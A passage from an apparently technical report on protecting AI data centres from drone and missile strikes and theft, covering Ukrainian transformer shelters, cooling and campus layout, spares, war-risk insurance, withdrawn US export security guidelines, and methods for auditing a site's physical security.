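Level II shelters have worked well. By October 2025, the commission knew of only one case in which a missile had broken through a finished shelter and destroyed the transformer inside. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal said in RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026) that some shelters have survived up to 20 hits by Shahed drones. In October 2026, he told parliament that Level II shelters covered 235 transformers and that equipment had been damaged in only one of the shelters in six months, according to 24 Канал's *Россия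 атаковала более 350 раз энергетику* (2026).

Shmyhal added that the best shelters have a rigid pre-detonation screen, an outer layer that sets off the warhead a short distance from the concrete so that the blast is weaker when it reaches the wall. Nets can also serve as a sacrificial layer. The news site 112.ua reports that one attack damaged the anti-drone net but left the concrete behind it intact.

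These results warrant caution because officials responsible for the shelters supplied most of them. Attackers also choose easier targets, which partly explains why few sheltered transformers are lost. Serhii Nahorniak, who sits on parliament's energy committee, says in *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers have concrete shelters and that Russia now aims jet-powered drones at those protected only by gabions. (Shmyhal's 235 probably includes other companies' transformers.) In September and October 2026, Russian strikes still hit more than 800 pieces of energy equipment.

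Sheltering only some transformers can still be enough if the system has spare capacity, though few AI campuses have as much as Ukraine's grid. Ukrenergo's former head, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, argued that the roughly 70 transformers then under concrete could supply all or nearly all of Ukraine's demand, because the full set can carry two to three times as much power as the country uses (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025)).

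Nobody had finished a Level III structure by October 2025, and work had stopped almost a year earlier. Foreign partners had declined to pay for the expensive, untested design.

Owners of Ukrainian power stations shelter the parts that are hardest to replace and prepare to repair the rest quickly. Ukraine has not tried to enclose whole stations. The head of its Restoration Agency said that covering one large thermal plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor. The same approach would suit an AI campus, which is similarly large.

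### Why a chiller cannot go in a concrete box

Transformers are easier to shelter in concrete than outdoor coolers because they give off much less heat. A transformer that carries 100 megawatts and loses 0.5% of it as heat gives off half a megawatt, which vents in the concrete can handle. The outdoor coolers for 100 megawatts of racks have to shed about 200 times as much.

Removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 5,800 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C as it passes through the coolers. At 5 metres per second, that airflow needs an inlet of more than 1,100 square metres, over four times the area of a tennis court, and an outlet of similar size. A solid roof over the coolers would trap the hot air, and walls placed too close could send it back into the intakes.

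Coolers therefore need protection that lets air through, and enough spacing and spare units that cooling can continue if some are lost. The table shows where each measure applies.

| Measure | Meant for | Defeated by | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net or mesh cage | Small propeller drones | Heavy one-way attack drones, missiles | Over coolers and rooftop fans |
| Rigid screen | One-way attack drones | Missiles, repeated hits | Outside a concrete shelter or roof |
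| Concrete shelter | One-way attack drones, fragments | Direct hits by larger missiles | Transformers, switchgear, pumps |
| Wall between outdoor units | Fragments and burning oil from the next unit | A direct hit on the unit itself | Between transformers and between groups of coolers |
| Underground hall | Drones and many missiles | Weapons built to penetrate the ground; hits on the surface plant | The most valuable or secret work |

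Nets fail against heavy drones because the drones carry too much kinetic energy. A 1 kg camera drone at 15 metres per second carries about 110 joules, while a 200 kg one-way attack drone at 50 metres per second carries 250,000, not counting its warhead. Engineers should measure how much each net or screen reduces airflow, since dust and sand will clog a fine mesh.

The hall's own roof is hard to strengthen once the hall is built. Half a metre of concrete over a hall of 200 by 100 m weighs about 24,000 tonnes, or 1.2 tonnes per square metre, far more than the frame of an ordinary steel shed can carry. An owner of an existing shed could instead put a separate concrete ceiling over a few small rooms, such as those for switchgear and pump controls. Similarly, Ukrenergo's newer "Level II-plus" shelters cover a substation's main control equipment as well as its transformers.

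Shelters are easier to build at a new site, before the equipment is switched on. According to Ukrainian News' *Over 50% of energy facilities have anti-drone protection installed*, Ukrainian crews have to switch equipment off while they build its shelter. A campus that may need shelters later should leave space for them and pour their foundations before it connects the transformers.

### Stopping one hit from spreading

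Dense racks fail quickly without coolant. A GB300 rack transfers about 120 kW of heat to its liquid coolant. If the rack and its nearby pipes hold 50 litres of water, that water warms by 10°C in about 17 seconds once the flow stops. The racks therefore have to shut down automatically, because nobody could do it by hand in time.

A tank of cold water can keep liquid cooling running for a few minutes after a strike disables the coolers. Five minutes of liquid cooling for the whole 100-megawatt site takes about 650 cubic metres, if the water can warm by 10°C and the pumps still have power. This is long enough to save work and shut down the racks in order, but not to repair a cooler.

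If all the racks at a site share one cooling loop, a single broken pipe can drain it and stop every rack. Separate loops limit the loss to the racks on the broken loop. Each loop needs its own pumps, coolers and automatic shut-off valves. Valves that join two loops let them share spare capacity, but they should normally stay closed.

For the same reason, each group of racks should have its own transformer, switchgear and cable route, and the routes should not share a trench. It makes sense for one cooling loop, one power feed and one fire compartment to serve the same racks. If each loop served half the racks in two compartments, losing one loop would disrupt both compartments.

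A fire compartment is a space whose walls, floor and ceiling can hold back a fire for a stated time, often one or two hours. Installers have to seal every hole they make for pipes and cables, or smoke will pass through and leave corrosive soot on racks that the fire never reached. Batteries and fuel should have their own compartments.

Many data halls put out fires with gas because it leaves electronics dry. But a hole in the roof lets the gas escape, so a site that expects drones still needs water. Sprinklers whose heads open only where it gets hot wet far fewer racks than a system that opens them all. Drains and raised thresholds keep the water in one compartment. At Amazon's damaged site the water stood 3 to 4 cm deep, so mounting cables and connectors 10 cm above the floor would help, though not against water from above.

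Firefighters also need a way to cut the power to one compartment. If the only switch they trust is the one for the whole site, they will cut power to the whole site, as they did in the UAE. The operator should label the switch for each compartment and practise using them with the fire service. After a fire, staff should keep power off any tray that may be wet or sooty until a technician has dried, cleaned and tested it.

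### One campus or several

The example site has 740 GB300 racks. The table shows the share of its computing that one hit would stop if the operator divided the racks into four equal blocks or spread them over four sites, assuming the hit disables everything in the part it strikes and nothing else.

| Layout | Cooling plant hit | Hall hit | Substation hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall with shared cooling and power | 100% | 100% | 100% |
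| Four blocks on one campus, shared substation | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Four blocks on one campus, separate substations | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The same, with a spare cooling plant and substation already connected | 0% after switching over | 25% | 0% after switching over |
| Four sites with one hall each | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Four sites, each with four separate blocks | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A quarter of the site is 185 racks, and 6% is about 46. Dividing the campus properly provides most of the improvement and costs less than buying land in four places. The second row shows that one shared item can cancel the benefit of the other measures.

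One hit takes out the same share of the hardware whether it is split among four blocks on one campus or four separate sites, but the two layouts are not equally safe. An unexploded warhead or the loss of a regional power line can close a whole campus, and several drones that get through together can hit several blocks. Sites far apart avoid these shared failures if they are not all within reach of the same enemy. But each site needs its own guards and spare parts, and air defences that could cover one campus may not cover four sites.

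#### Moving inference and training

Inference is fairly easy to move between sites because each copy of a model answers requests on its own group of accelerators. The operator can send requests to copies elsewhere, provided customers can accept slightly slower replies and the law lets their data leave the country. 404 Media reported that AWS told customers in the Gulf to recover from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

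If an attack disables one site, the others need spare capacity to take over its work. If four equal sites each run at 75% of capacity, any three can carry the full load. But leaving the remaining quarter idle would forgo about $780 million a year in rent at October's prices. It would be much cheaper to fill that quarter with work that can wait, such as experiments, and pause that work after an attack.

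A large training run is harder to move because its accelerators exchange results constantly. If a quarter of the racks fail, the whole run stops. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume the run. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure loses 15 minutes of work on average, worth about $90,000 in rent on the example site. Replacing the 185 racks would cost about $740 million at Morgan Stanley's price for the largest buyers.

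The run can resume on the surviving three-quarters of the racks, but 30 days of remaining work would then take at least 40. The checkpoint also has to survive, so developers should keep a copy off campus. If it fills 20 terabytes, sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 27 minutes, just fast enough to keep up with new checkpoints. Developers can split one run across distant sites if they have very fast links or exchange results less often, but a hit on one site then interrupts work at all of them.

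### Halls underground

UAE officials are revising the design of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi to protect it from aerial attack, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Unnamed sources said the single 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, with some halls underground. Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains. Blast-resistant concrete, air defences and extra power and cooling are also under discussion.

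None of this is settled. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, is expected to continue at its current site, with some changes to protect it. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war, so moving later phases elsewhere might reduce the danger more than burying them there. The UAE's mountains are mainly in the north and north-east, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

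Larry Hall, who sells converted bunkers in Kansas, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that an underground data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as one above ground. For a hall of 200 by 100 m, burial would add about $215 million to the cost of the structure, or 7% of the price of the racks in the example. That is $8.6 million a year over 25 years. If burial halved the loss from a $1 billion hit, it would pay for itself when the annual chance of such a hit was above about 1.7%.

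Delay may be the stronger objection. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. A year's delay would postpone up to $3.1 billion in rent from the example site, although the owner could put the racks elsewhere in the meantime.

Burying a data centre cannot protect its whole cooling system. Water can carry the heat to the surface through a pipe about 1.2 m across and return through another, but the coolers there need open air, so they stay exposed, as do the incoming power lines. Burial therefore does much more to protect the chips than to keep the service running, and it makes most sense for hardware or data that the owner could not replace. People inside also need escape routes and a way to clear smoke, and technicians will find it harder to bring in heavy racks.

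Ukraine's experience suggests burying smaller items first. Ukrenergo has put one substation underground and begun a second, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each, according to *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026). Nahorniak says that three underground buildings for the relays that control and protect substations have worked well. Relays and switchgear give off little heat, so they are much easier to bury than coolers.

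Most operators will probably do better to spread their data and hardware across several sites. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. Copying data does not replace lost accelerators, but an operator with enough accelerators elsewhere can at least keep serving its customers.

### Spares and replacement times

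The most expensive parts of a site may not be the slowest to replace. New racks may arrive within months, but a large transformer can take years, so a hall full of racks could stand idle without one. Owners who replace GB300 racks with a newer model may also have to alter the hall's power and cooling, and the delivery time for the racks does not include that work.

Suppose a spare transformer for one 25-megawatt block costs $5 million and lasts 25 years, with upkeep of $100,000 a year. The total is then $300,000 a year. If the block loses its transformer, the spare lets its 185 racks restart after four weeks instead of a year, which saves about $720 million in rent. On these assumed figures, the spare pays for itself if the chance of needing it is more than about 0.04% a year. It would also help after an ordinary fault or fire, so it is worth having even in a peaceful country.

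A spare transformer must match the site's voltages and connections, and it should be stored far enough from the transformers it might replace that one attack cannot destroy both. Ukrenergo keeps a reserve of large transformers, whereas most of Ukraine's regional grid companies have very few. Smaller, easily transported units can restore part of the supply sooner, and *Innovative technologies for protecting Ukraine’s critical energy infrastructure under wartime conditions* found that compact modular transformers helped to restore power quickly.

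The same calculation supports keeping pumps, valves, cooler fans and control boards in stock. The operator should also have contracts with repair crews willing to work in a war zone.

### War-risk insurance

Ordinary commercial property policies exclude war, so an owner has to buy separate cover. Marsh, an insurance broker, says in *Middle East conflict* that political violence insurance can pay for physical damage, losses from a shutdown and the cost of restarting. Terrorism insurance is narrower. According to the trade publication Global Reinsurance, several UAE businesses that Iran hit, including Dubai's main airport, had bought only terrorism cover, which may not pay out.

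War cover became much scarcer after the strikes. According to Joe Peiser of the broker Aon, cited in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), the annual price of $100 million of cover in the region rose from $250,000 to $5 million. The most cover a developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. These were April prices and may have changed since.

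At those prices, the owner of the example site could insure about 3% of the value of its racks. The premium is 5% of the maximum payout, so the owner would break even only if the site suffered a loss of at least $100 million once every 20 years on average. At the 1.5% annual probability used earlier for a site that a war could reach, the expected payout is $1.5 million, less than a third of the premium. A company might still buy the policy because its lenders require it.

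Large sites are hard to insure fully even in peacetime. Delpuech (2026), writing in *Viewpoint* for the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings, puts the insurable value of a single very large campus at $20 billion to $30 billion. He expects owners to keep carrying much of the risk of lost IT equipment and interrupted business themselves. Dividing a campus into separate blocks may also make it easier to insure, because it lowers the largest loss an insurer could face from one hit.

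Owners should also check how a policy defines war. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, expects disputes over the line between war and terrorism. It cites a 2023 ruling in which a New Jersey court held that insurers could not use a standard war exclusion to refuse payment for a state-sponsored cyberattack on the drug company Merck. There is little room for argument when a government admits to firing a missile, but after sabotage by unknown people or an attack by a drone that no government claims, the owner could spend years in court while paying for the repairs itself.

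## Checking that a site meets its security requirements

Fences, sensors and shelters protect a site only if they work as designed, so someone has to test them against a list of requirements. The most specific public list for AI data centres comes from an American export rule that the government never enforced and later withdrew.

### The US guidelines for validated data centres

In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Under the rule, a data-centre operator abroad could apply for validated end user status, which let it receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to meet the BIS guidelines in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations.

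The guidelines require the operator to apply NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for government computer systems, as strictly as FedRAMP High, the top level for cloud services that hold unclassified government data. They also add nine further controls. One requires guards at chosen entrances around the clock. Another requires testers to try to get past the site's physical access controls, although the operator decides how often and whether the guards know in advance. An accredited outside assessor must confirm compliance every year. These assessors normally check cloud services, so some may know much more about network security than physical security.

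The table lists the main physical requirements.

| Subject | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Roving guards at all hours, or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response | When the clock starts, and whether the limit also applies to the guards |
| Server core areas | No windows | Vents and roofs |
| Seizure | Procedures to address and prevent the seizure of chips | Who might seize them, and what staff should do |
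| Shipment | A security plan made with the chip supplier, covering approved shippers, chain of custody, tampering and inspection on arrival | How strict each measure should be |
| Theft, loss or tampering in transit | A report to BIS within 30 days | Whether the 30 days run from the event or its discovery |
| Chip counts | A count for every site each 1 February and 1 August, including chips lost, damaged, moved or sold | How often BIS would check the count |

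Either guards or fence sensors would meet the requirement, but their chances of detecting an intruder can differ greatly. Suppose a patrol passes each stretch of fence once an hour and can see it for two minutes. If an intruder needs one minute to get through, the patrol has only a 5% chance of seeing him. A working fence sensor would be far more likely to detect him.

Six months is a long gap between counts, because a theft on 2 February would not appear until the count of 1 August. The 30-day deadline is in the paragraph on shipping, so it does not clearly cover a theft from the data hall.

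The seizure requirement is hard to interpret because the host government is the party most likely to seize chips abroad, and a company's guards cannot lawfully fight the local police. Under a realistic procedure, staff might erase the keys held in the chips, so that nobody can recover models from the hardware, and notify BIS immediately.

#### Three paragraphs from a SCIF manual

The guidelines also require compliance with three paragraphs of *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the US Department of Defense's criteria for building SCIFs.

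The first paragraph requires very little. The standard SCIF wall drawings are only suggestions, and designers may vary the construction if the wall still meets the security standards. A designer who read only the paragraphs BIS cited could miss stricter requirements in nearby ones. One requires walls to run from the true floor to the true ceiling, and another requires bars or mesh on most vents larger than 619 square centimetres.

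Emergency exits must have no handle or lock on the outside, an approved deadbolt, and a 24-hour alarm that also sounds at the door. They must also meet the general requirements for perimeter doors, which include solid construction without glass.

The third covers intrusion alarms. Doors and any other opening large enough for a person need sensors, and motion detectors must cover either the areas that hold valuable items or the routes to them. The system needs 24 hours of standby power. Emergency exits need monitoring at all times, but the alarms have to protect the rest of the space only when nobody is in it. A data hall with technicians on every shift may seldom be empty, so its motion detectors could be off for most of the year and still comply.

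*UFC 4-010-05* bans cameras inside the secure area, but BIS did not cite the paragraph containing that ban either, so a validated data centre could have used cameras to watch its racks.

### What is in force now

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an online copy of the code, still showed the guidelines on 26 August 2026. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May decision by Congress's auditors, found that the rule was still legally in effect but that the department was acting as though it had already been removed.

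BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as removing most of the rule's provisions. Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that these include the programme for validated data centres. If so, the guidelines no longer apply to anyone, though a customer or insurer could still write them into a contract.

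Later approvals have focused on who receives and uses the chips. In July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gave the UAE's government agencies and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, licence-free access to advanced chips there. The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 received the same access until 6 April 2027. After that, they must apply to keep it unless they have become American companies.

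The UAE rule sets no physical-security terms for data centres, although it took effect only four months after drones hit Amazon's buildings there. The separate agreement between the two governments could contain such terms, but the rule does not set them out. Companies other than the eight American ones can apply for the same access, and BIS considers their compliance record case by case. The government has 30 days to decide, which leaves little time to inspect a site. The rule does make protection easier by letting the eight American companies import thermal cameras and similar security equipment for their data centres without a licence.

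The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also requires a licence to send chips to any data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Previously, export controls did not stop data centres abroad from renting these companies remote access to chips they could not buy, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The data centre requirement partly closes a gap that location checks leave, but it does not protect the chips from intruders.

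In January 2026, BIS (2026) began to consider exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, if the applicant meets certain conditions. Any individual licence can also carry its own conditions, which are usually confidential, so an operator should check the licences for its chips before concluding that it has no security obligations to BIS.

### What the other documents cover

None of the four documents in the table sets a standoff distance or a requirement for drones.

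| Document | Main subject | Standoff | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement No. 10 | Approved data centres abroad | None | None |
| NIST SP 800-239, draft | The computing environment | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis | Gaps in common standards at AI training sites | Not among its key gaps | Not among its key gaps |
| Security Industry Association's principles | General advice to data-centre owners | Choice of site, with no distances | None |

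The guidelines in Supplement No. 10 require the operator to analyse its enemies' capabilities and the probability of an attack. A careful operator in the Gulf would include drones in that analysis, but an assessor could not fail a site for having no sensor to detect them.

The title of NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) could mislead a buyer, because the draft uses "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment. It covers computing, storage, access and management, and leaves the perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate project. An operator could therefore describe itself as following NIST's advice on AI data-centre security without having considered its perimeter. The draft's four "zones" are also parts of a computer system and have no physical boundaries.

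Guo and Tomlinson point out that a traditional audit records a site at one moment, while an AI data centre changes constantly. They propose automatic, continuous records of how data moves. A live inventory of trays applies the same idea to hardware.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including NIST 800-53, with the needs of data centres that train leading models, and found that the standards were not designed for such sites. For example, they do not treat checkpoints as critical data, although each checkpoint contains a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's strictest set of controls and adding what AI sites need. Supplement No. 10 did roughly that, but added little about the building.

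The Security Industry Association offers 12 principles as a basis for more detailed advice that it has yet to publish. Most are sensible but too general to test. An inspector can test whether a door holds for eight minutes, but not whether a site has "proportionate security friction", the association's term for controls that inconvenience people no more than the risk justifies. The association also advises using fewer brands and systems, which makes maintenance easier, but two layers of defence that share a radar can fail together.

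IAPS argued for a standard that governments could use in purchasing and export rules, and that companies could use to prove their security to insurers and customers. The SL5 draft partly meets this need but sets no blast distance. For now, an operator has to write its own checklist from its design threats. It can take standoff distances from the Department of Defense's planning tables, and work out how much warning of drones it needs from the time its staff take to reach shelter.

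### How to check a site

#### Documents and walk-through

The inspector starts by reading the design threats, site drawings, barrier test reports, guard rotas, alarm logs and hardware records. Inspectors often learn more by comparing these documents than by reading each alone. If a work order shows that builders cut a hole for a pipe, a later record should show that someone sealed it. If the alarm log has no entries for a windy week, the fence sensors may have been off.

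The inspector then walks each route that an intruder described in the design threats might take, and compares each barrier on it with the drawing and the test report. The inspector should measure the standoff distance from the nearest place a vehicle can stop, which may be a new lay-by or a contractor's car park that is not on the plan. A second visit at night will show whether the lights and cameras work and whether staff prop doors open.

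#### Serial-number sampling

Random sampling works for missing trays as well as for dummy servers. If a share p of the trays is missing, the chance that n random checks find none of the missing ones is:

(1 − p)^n

Suppose 1% of the trays are missing. Each check then has a 99% chance of picking a tray that is present. The chance of finding no missing trays in 300 checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. As a shortcut, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the share of trays missing.

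The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. On the example site of 740 racks, 1% of the 13,320 trays is 133 trays, worth about $32 million, and 296 checks would be enough. If two people need five minutes for each check, 300 checks take them 25 hours.

Small thefts are much harder to find. If only ten trays are missing, worth $2.4 million, 300 checks have a 20% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would have to check about 3,450 trays to raise that chance to 95%.

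The inspector must draw the sample from the purchase records and then look for those serial numbers in the racks, because a sample picked from the aisles cannot reveal missing trays. A smaller sample, traced from the racks back to the records, can reveal hardware with false labels or no paperwork. As with dummy servers, the inspector should choose the serial numbers after arriving and require electronic proof of each tray's identity.

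Spares need a separate check because they are easier to steal than trays in a rack, and a random sample of 300 trays would include only about six of the site's 267 boxed spares. Finding a 1% loss among the spares would mean checking about 170 of them, so staff may as well count them all. For trays away for repair, the inspector should ask the repairer directly for a list of serial numbers.

#### Timed intrusion exercises

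In a timed exercise, testers play intruders and guards respond. The testers walk the route and, instead of breaking through each barrier, wait at it for as long as an identical one held out in a test. The clock starts at the first alarm and stops when enough guards to deal with the attack stand between the testers and their target.

Such exercises can be dangerous, especially if the guards carry weapons. The police need to know beforehand, the testers should carry written authorisation, and a controller on site must be able to stop the exercise. A few senior managers should know the date, but most guards should not.

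Guards who take 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes, would miss a 15-minute limit about 16% of the time, but would probably pass a single exercise. If the operator runs 29 exercises and the guards arrive in time for every one, it can be 95% confident that they do so at least 90% of the time. At one exercise every two weeks, this would take just over a year. Some exercises should take place at night, on holidays and during shift changes, when the response is likely to be slowest.

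#### Alarm tests

Staff can test every door sensor by opening the door and asking the control room which door opened. A tester checks the fence sensors by climbing or shaking sample sections of the fence in different weather. Staff need 59 detections in a row to be 95% confident that the sensors detect at least 95% of such attempts.

A sensor test should continue until someone acts on the alarm. A sensor that raises 40 false alarms a night may still detect every intruder, but guards will soon stop checking its alarms. The inspector can compare the alarm log with video to see how often and how quickly guards checked.

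The inspector should also cut the alarm system's mains power. The system should switch to standby power without raising an intruder alarm and send a mains-failure signal to the control room. Cutting the main communications line will show whether the second route works.

#### Drone-detection trials

The operator and supplier should agree the trial conditions in writing, including the drones, their speeds, heights and directions, the weather limits and the load on the cooling plant. The trial also needs long periods without a test drone, to count false alarms. The pilots must follow ordinary aviation law, and the operator should warn neighbours and the police.

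Each test drone should record its own position so that the evaluators can work out how far away it was when it was first detected. If a site needs 60 seconds of warning of a drone flying at 50 metres per second, the evaluators should count only detections at 3 km or more. The test drone can fly more slowly if it reflects radar about as strongly as the drone in the design threat.

More test flights make it easier to tell a good detection system from a poor one. With 20 flights and a pass mark of 19, a system that detects 95% of drones at the agreed distance would fail about a quarter of the time, and one that detects only 80% would pass 7% of the time. With 60 flights and a pass mark of 54, the 95% system would pass 97% of the time and the 80% system 3%. Sixty flights may take several days, but that costs little compared with buying the wrong system.

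### Passing an audit without being protected

Suppose the example site meets every physical requirement in Supplement No. 10. It has a fence with sensors, guards who arrive in 15 minutes, no windows in its halls and a certificate from an outside assessor. But intruders can still reach the cooling pumps in four minutes and stop the racks, and a drone can hit the transformers, which stand beside a public road. The certificate is still correct, because no requirement covers pumps, roads or drones.

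A site can also miss a failure because of how it measures response time. If guards record only their journey, the logged time may be 14 minutes. If checking the alarm took another three minutes and calling the guards took two, the full response took 19 minutes, long enough for the thief in the earlier example to leave with two trays.

A certificate also goes out of date. If faults are equally likely to appear at any time of year and only the annual audit would find them, they go undetected for six months on average. On a site that is still growing, a new hall may open the week after the audit and go unassessed until the next one. Advance notice makes the audit less informative, because managers can bring in extra guards and tidy the storeroom beforehand.

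A well-protected site can also fail the check. A hall with one small, thick window would fail under the guidelines, even if guards could reach any part of the site in three minutes. Bricking up the window would allow the hall to pass but add little protection.

An audit is more useful if the inspector reports on each design threat as well as each requirement. For example, if the threat is three people heading for the pumps, the report should identify the sensor that would detect them first and give the measured delay after detection and the measured response time. If the guards would arrive too late, the site has failed that test, even if it is certified. For a threat the operator has decided not to resist, such as a missile, the inspector should instead test the recovery plan by having staff move real work to another site.

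The operator usually chooses and pays the assessor, who may hesitate to report serious faults for fear of losing a client. A large customer or insurer could choose the assessor instead, and changing assessors every few years would bring in someone who has not already approved the same arrangements. Each fault needs a deadline and a named person responsible for fixing it. After the repair, the assessor should repeat the test that revealed the fault, because a stronger door that resists attack for eight minutes in a factory test may last only three in a badly fitted frame.
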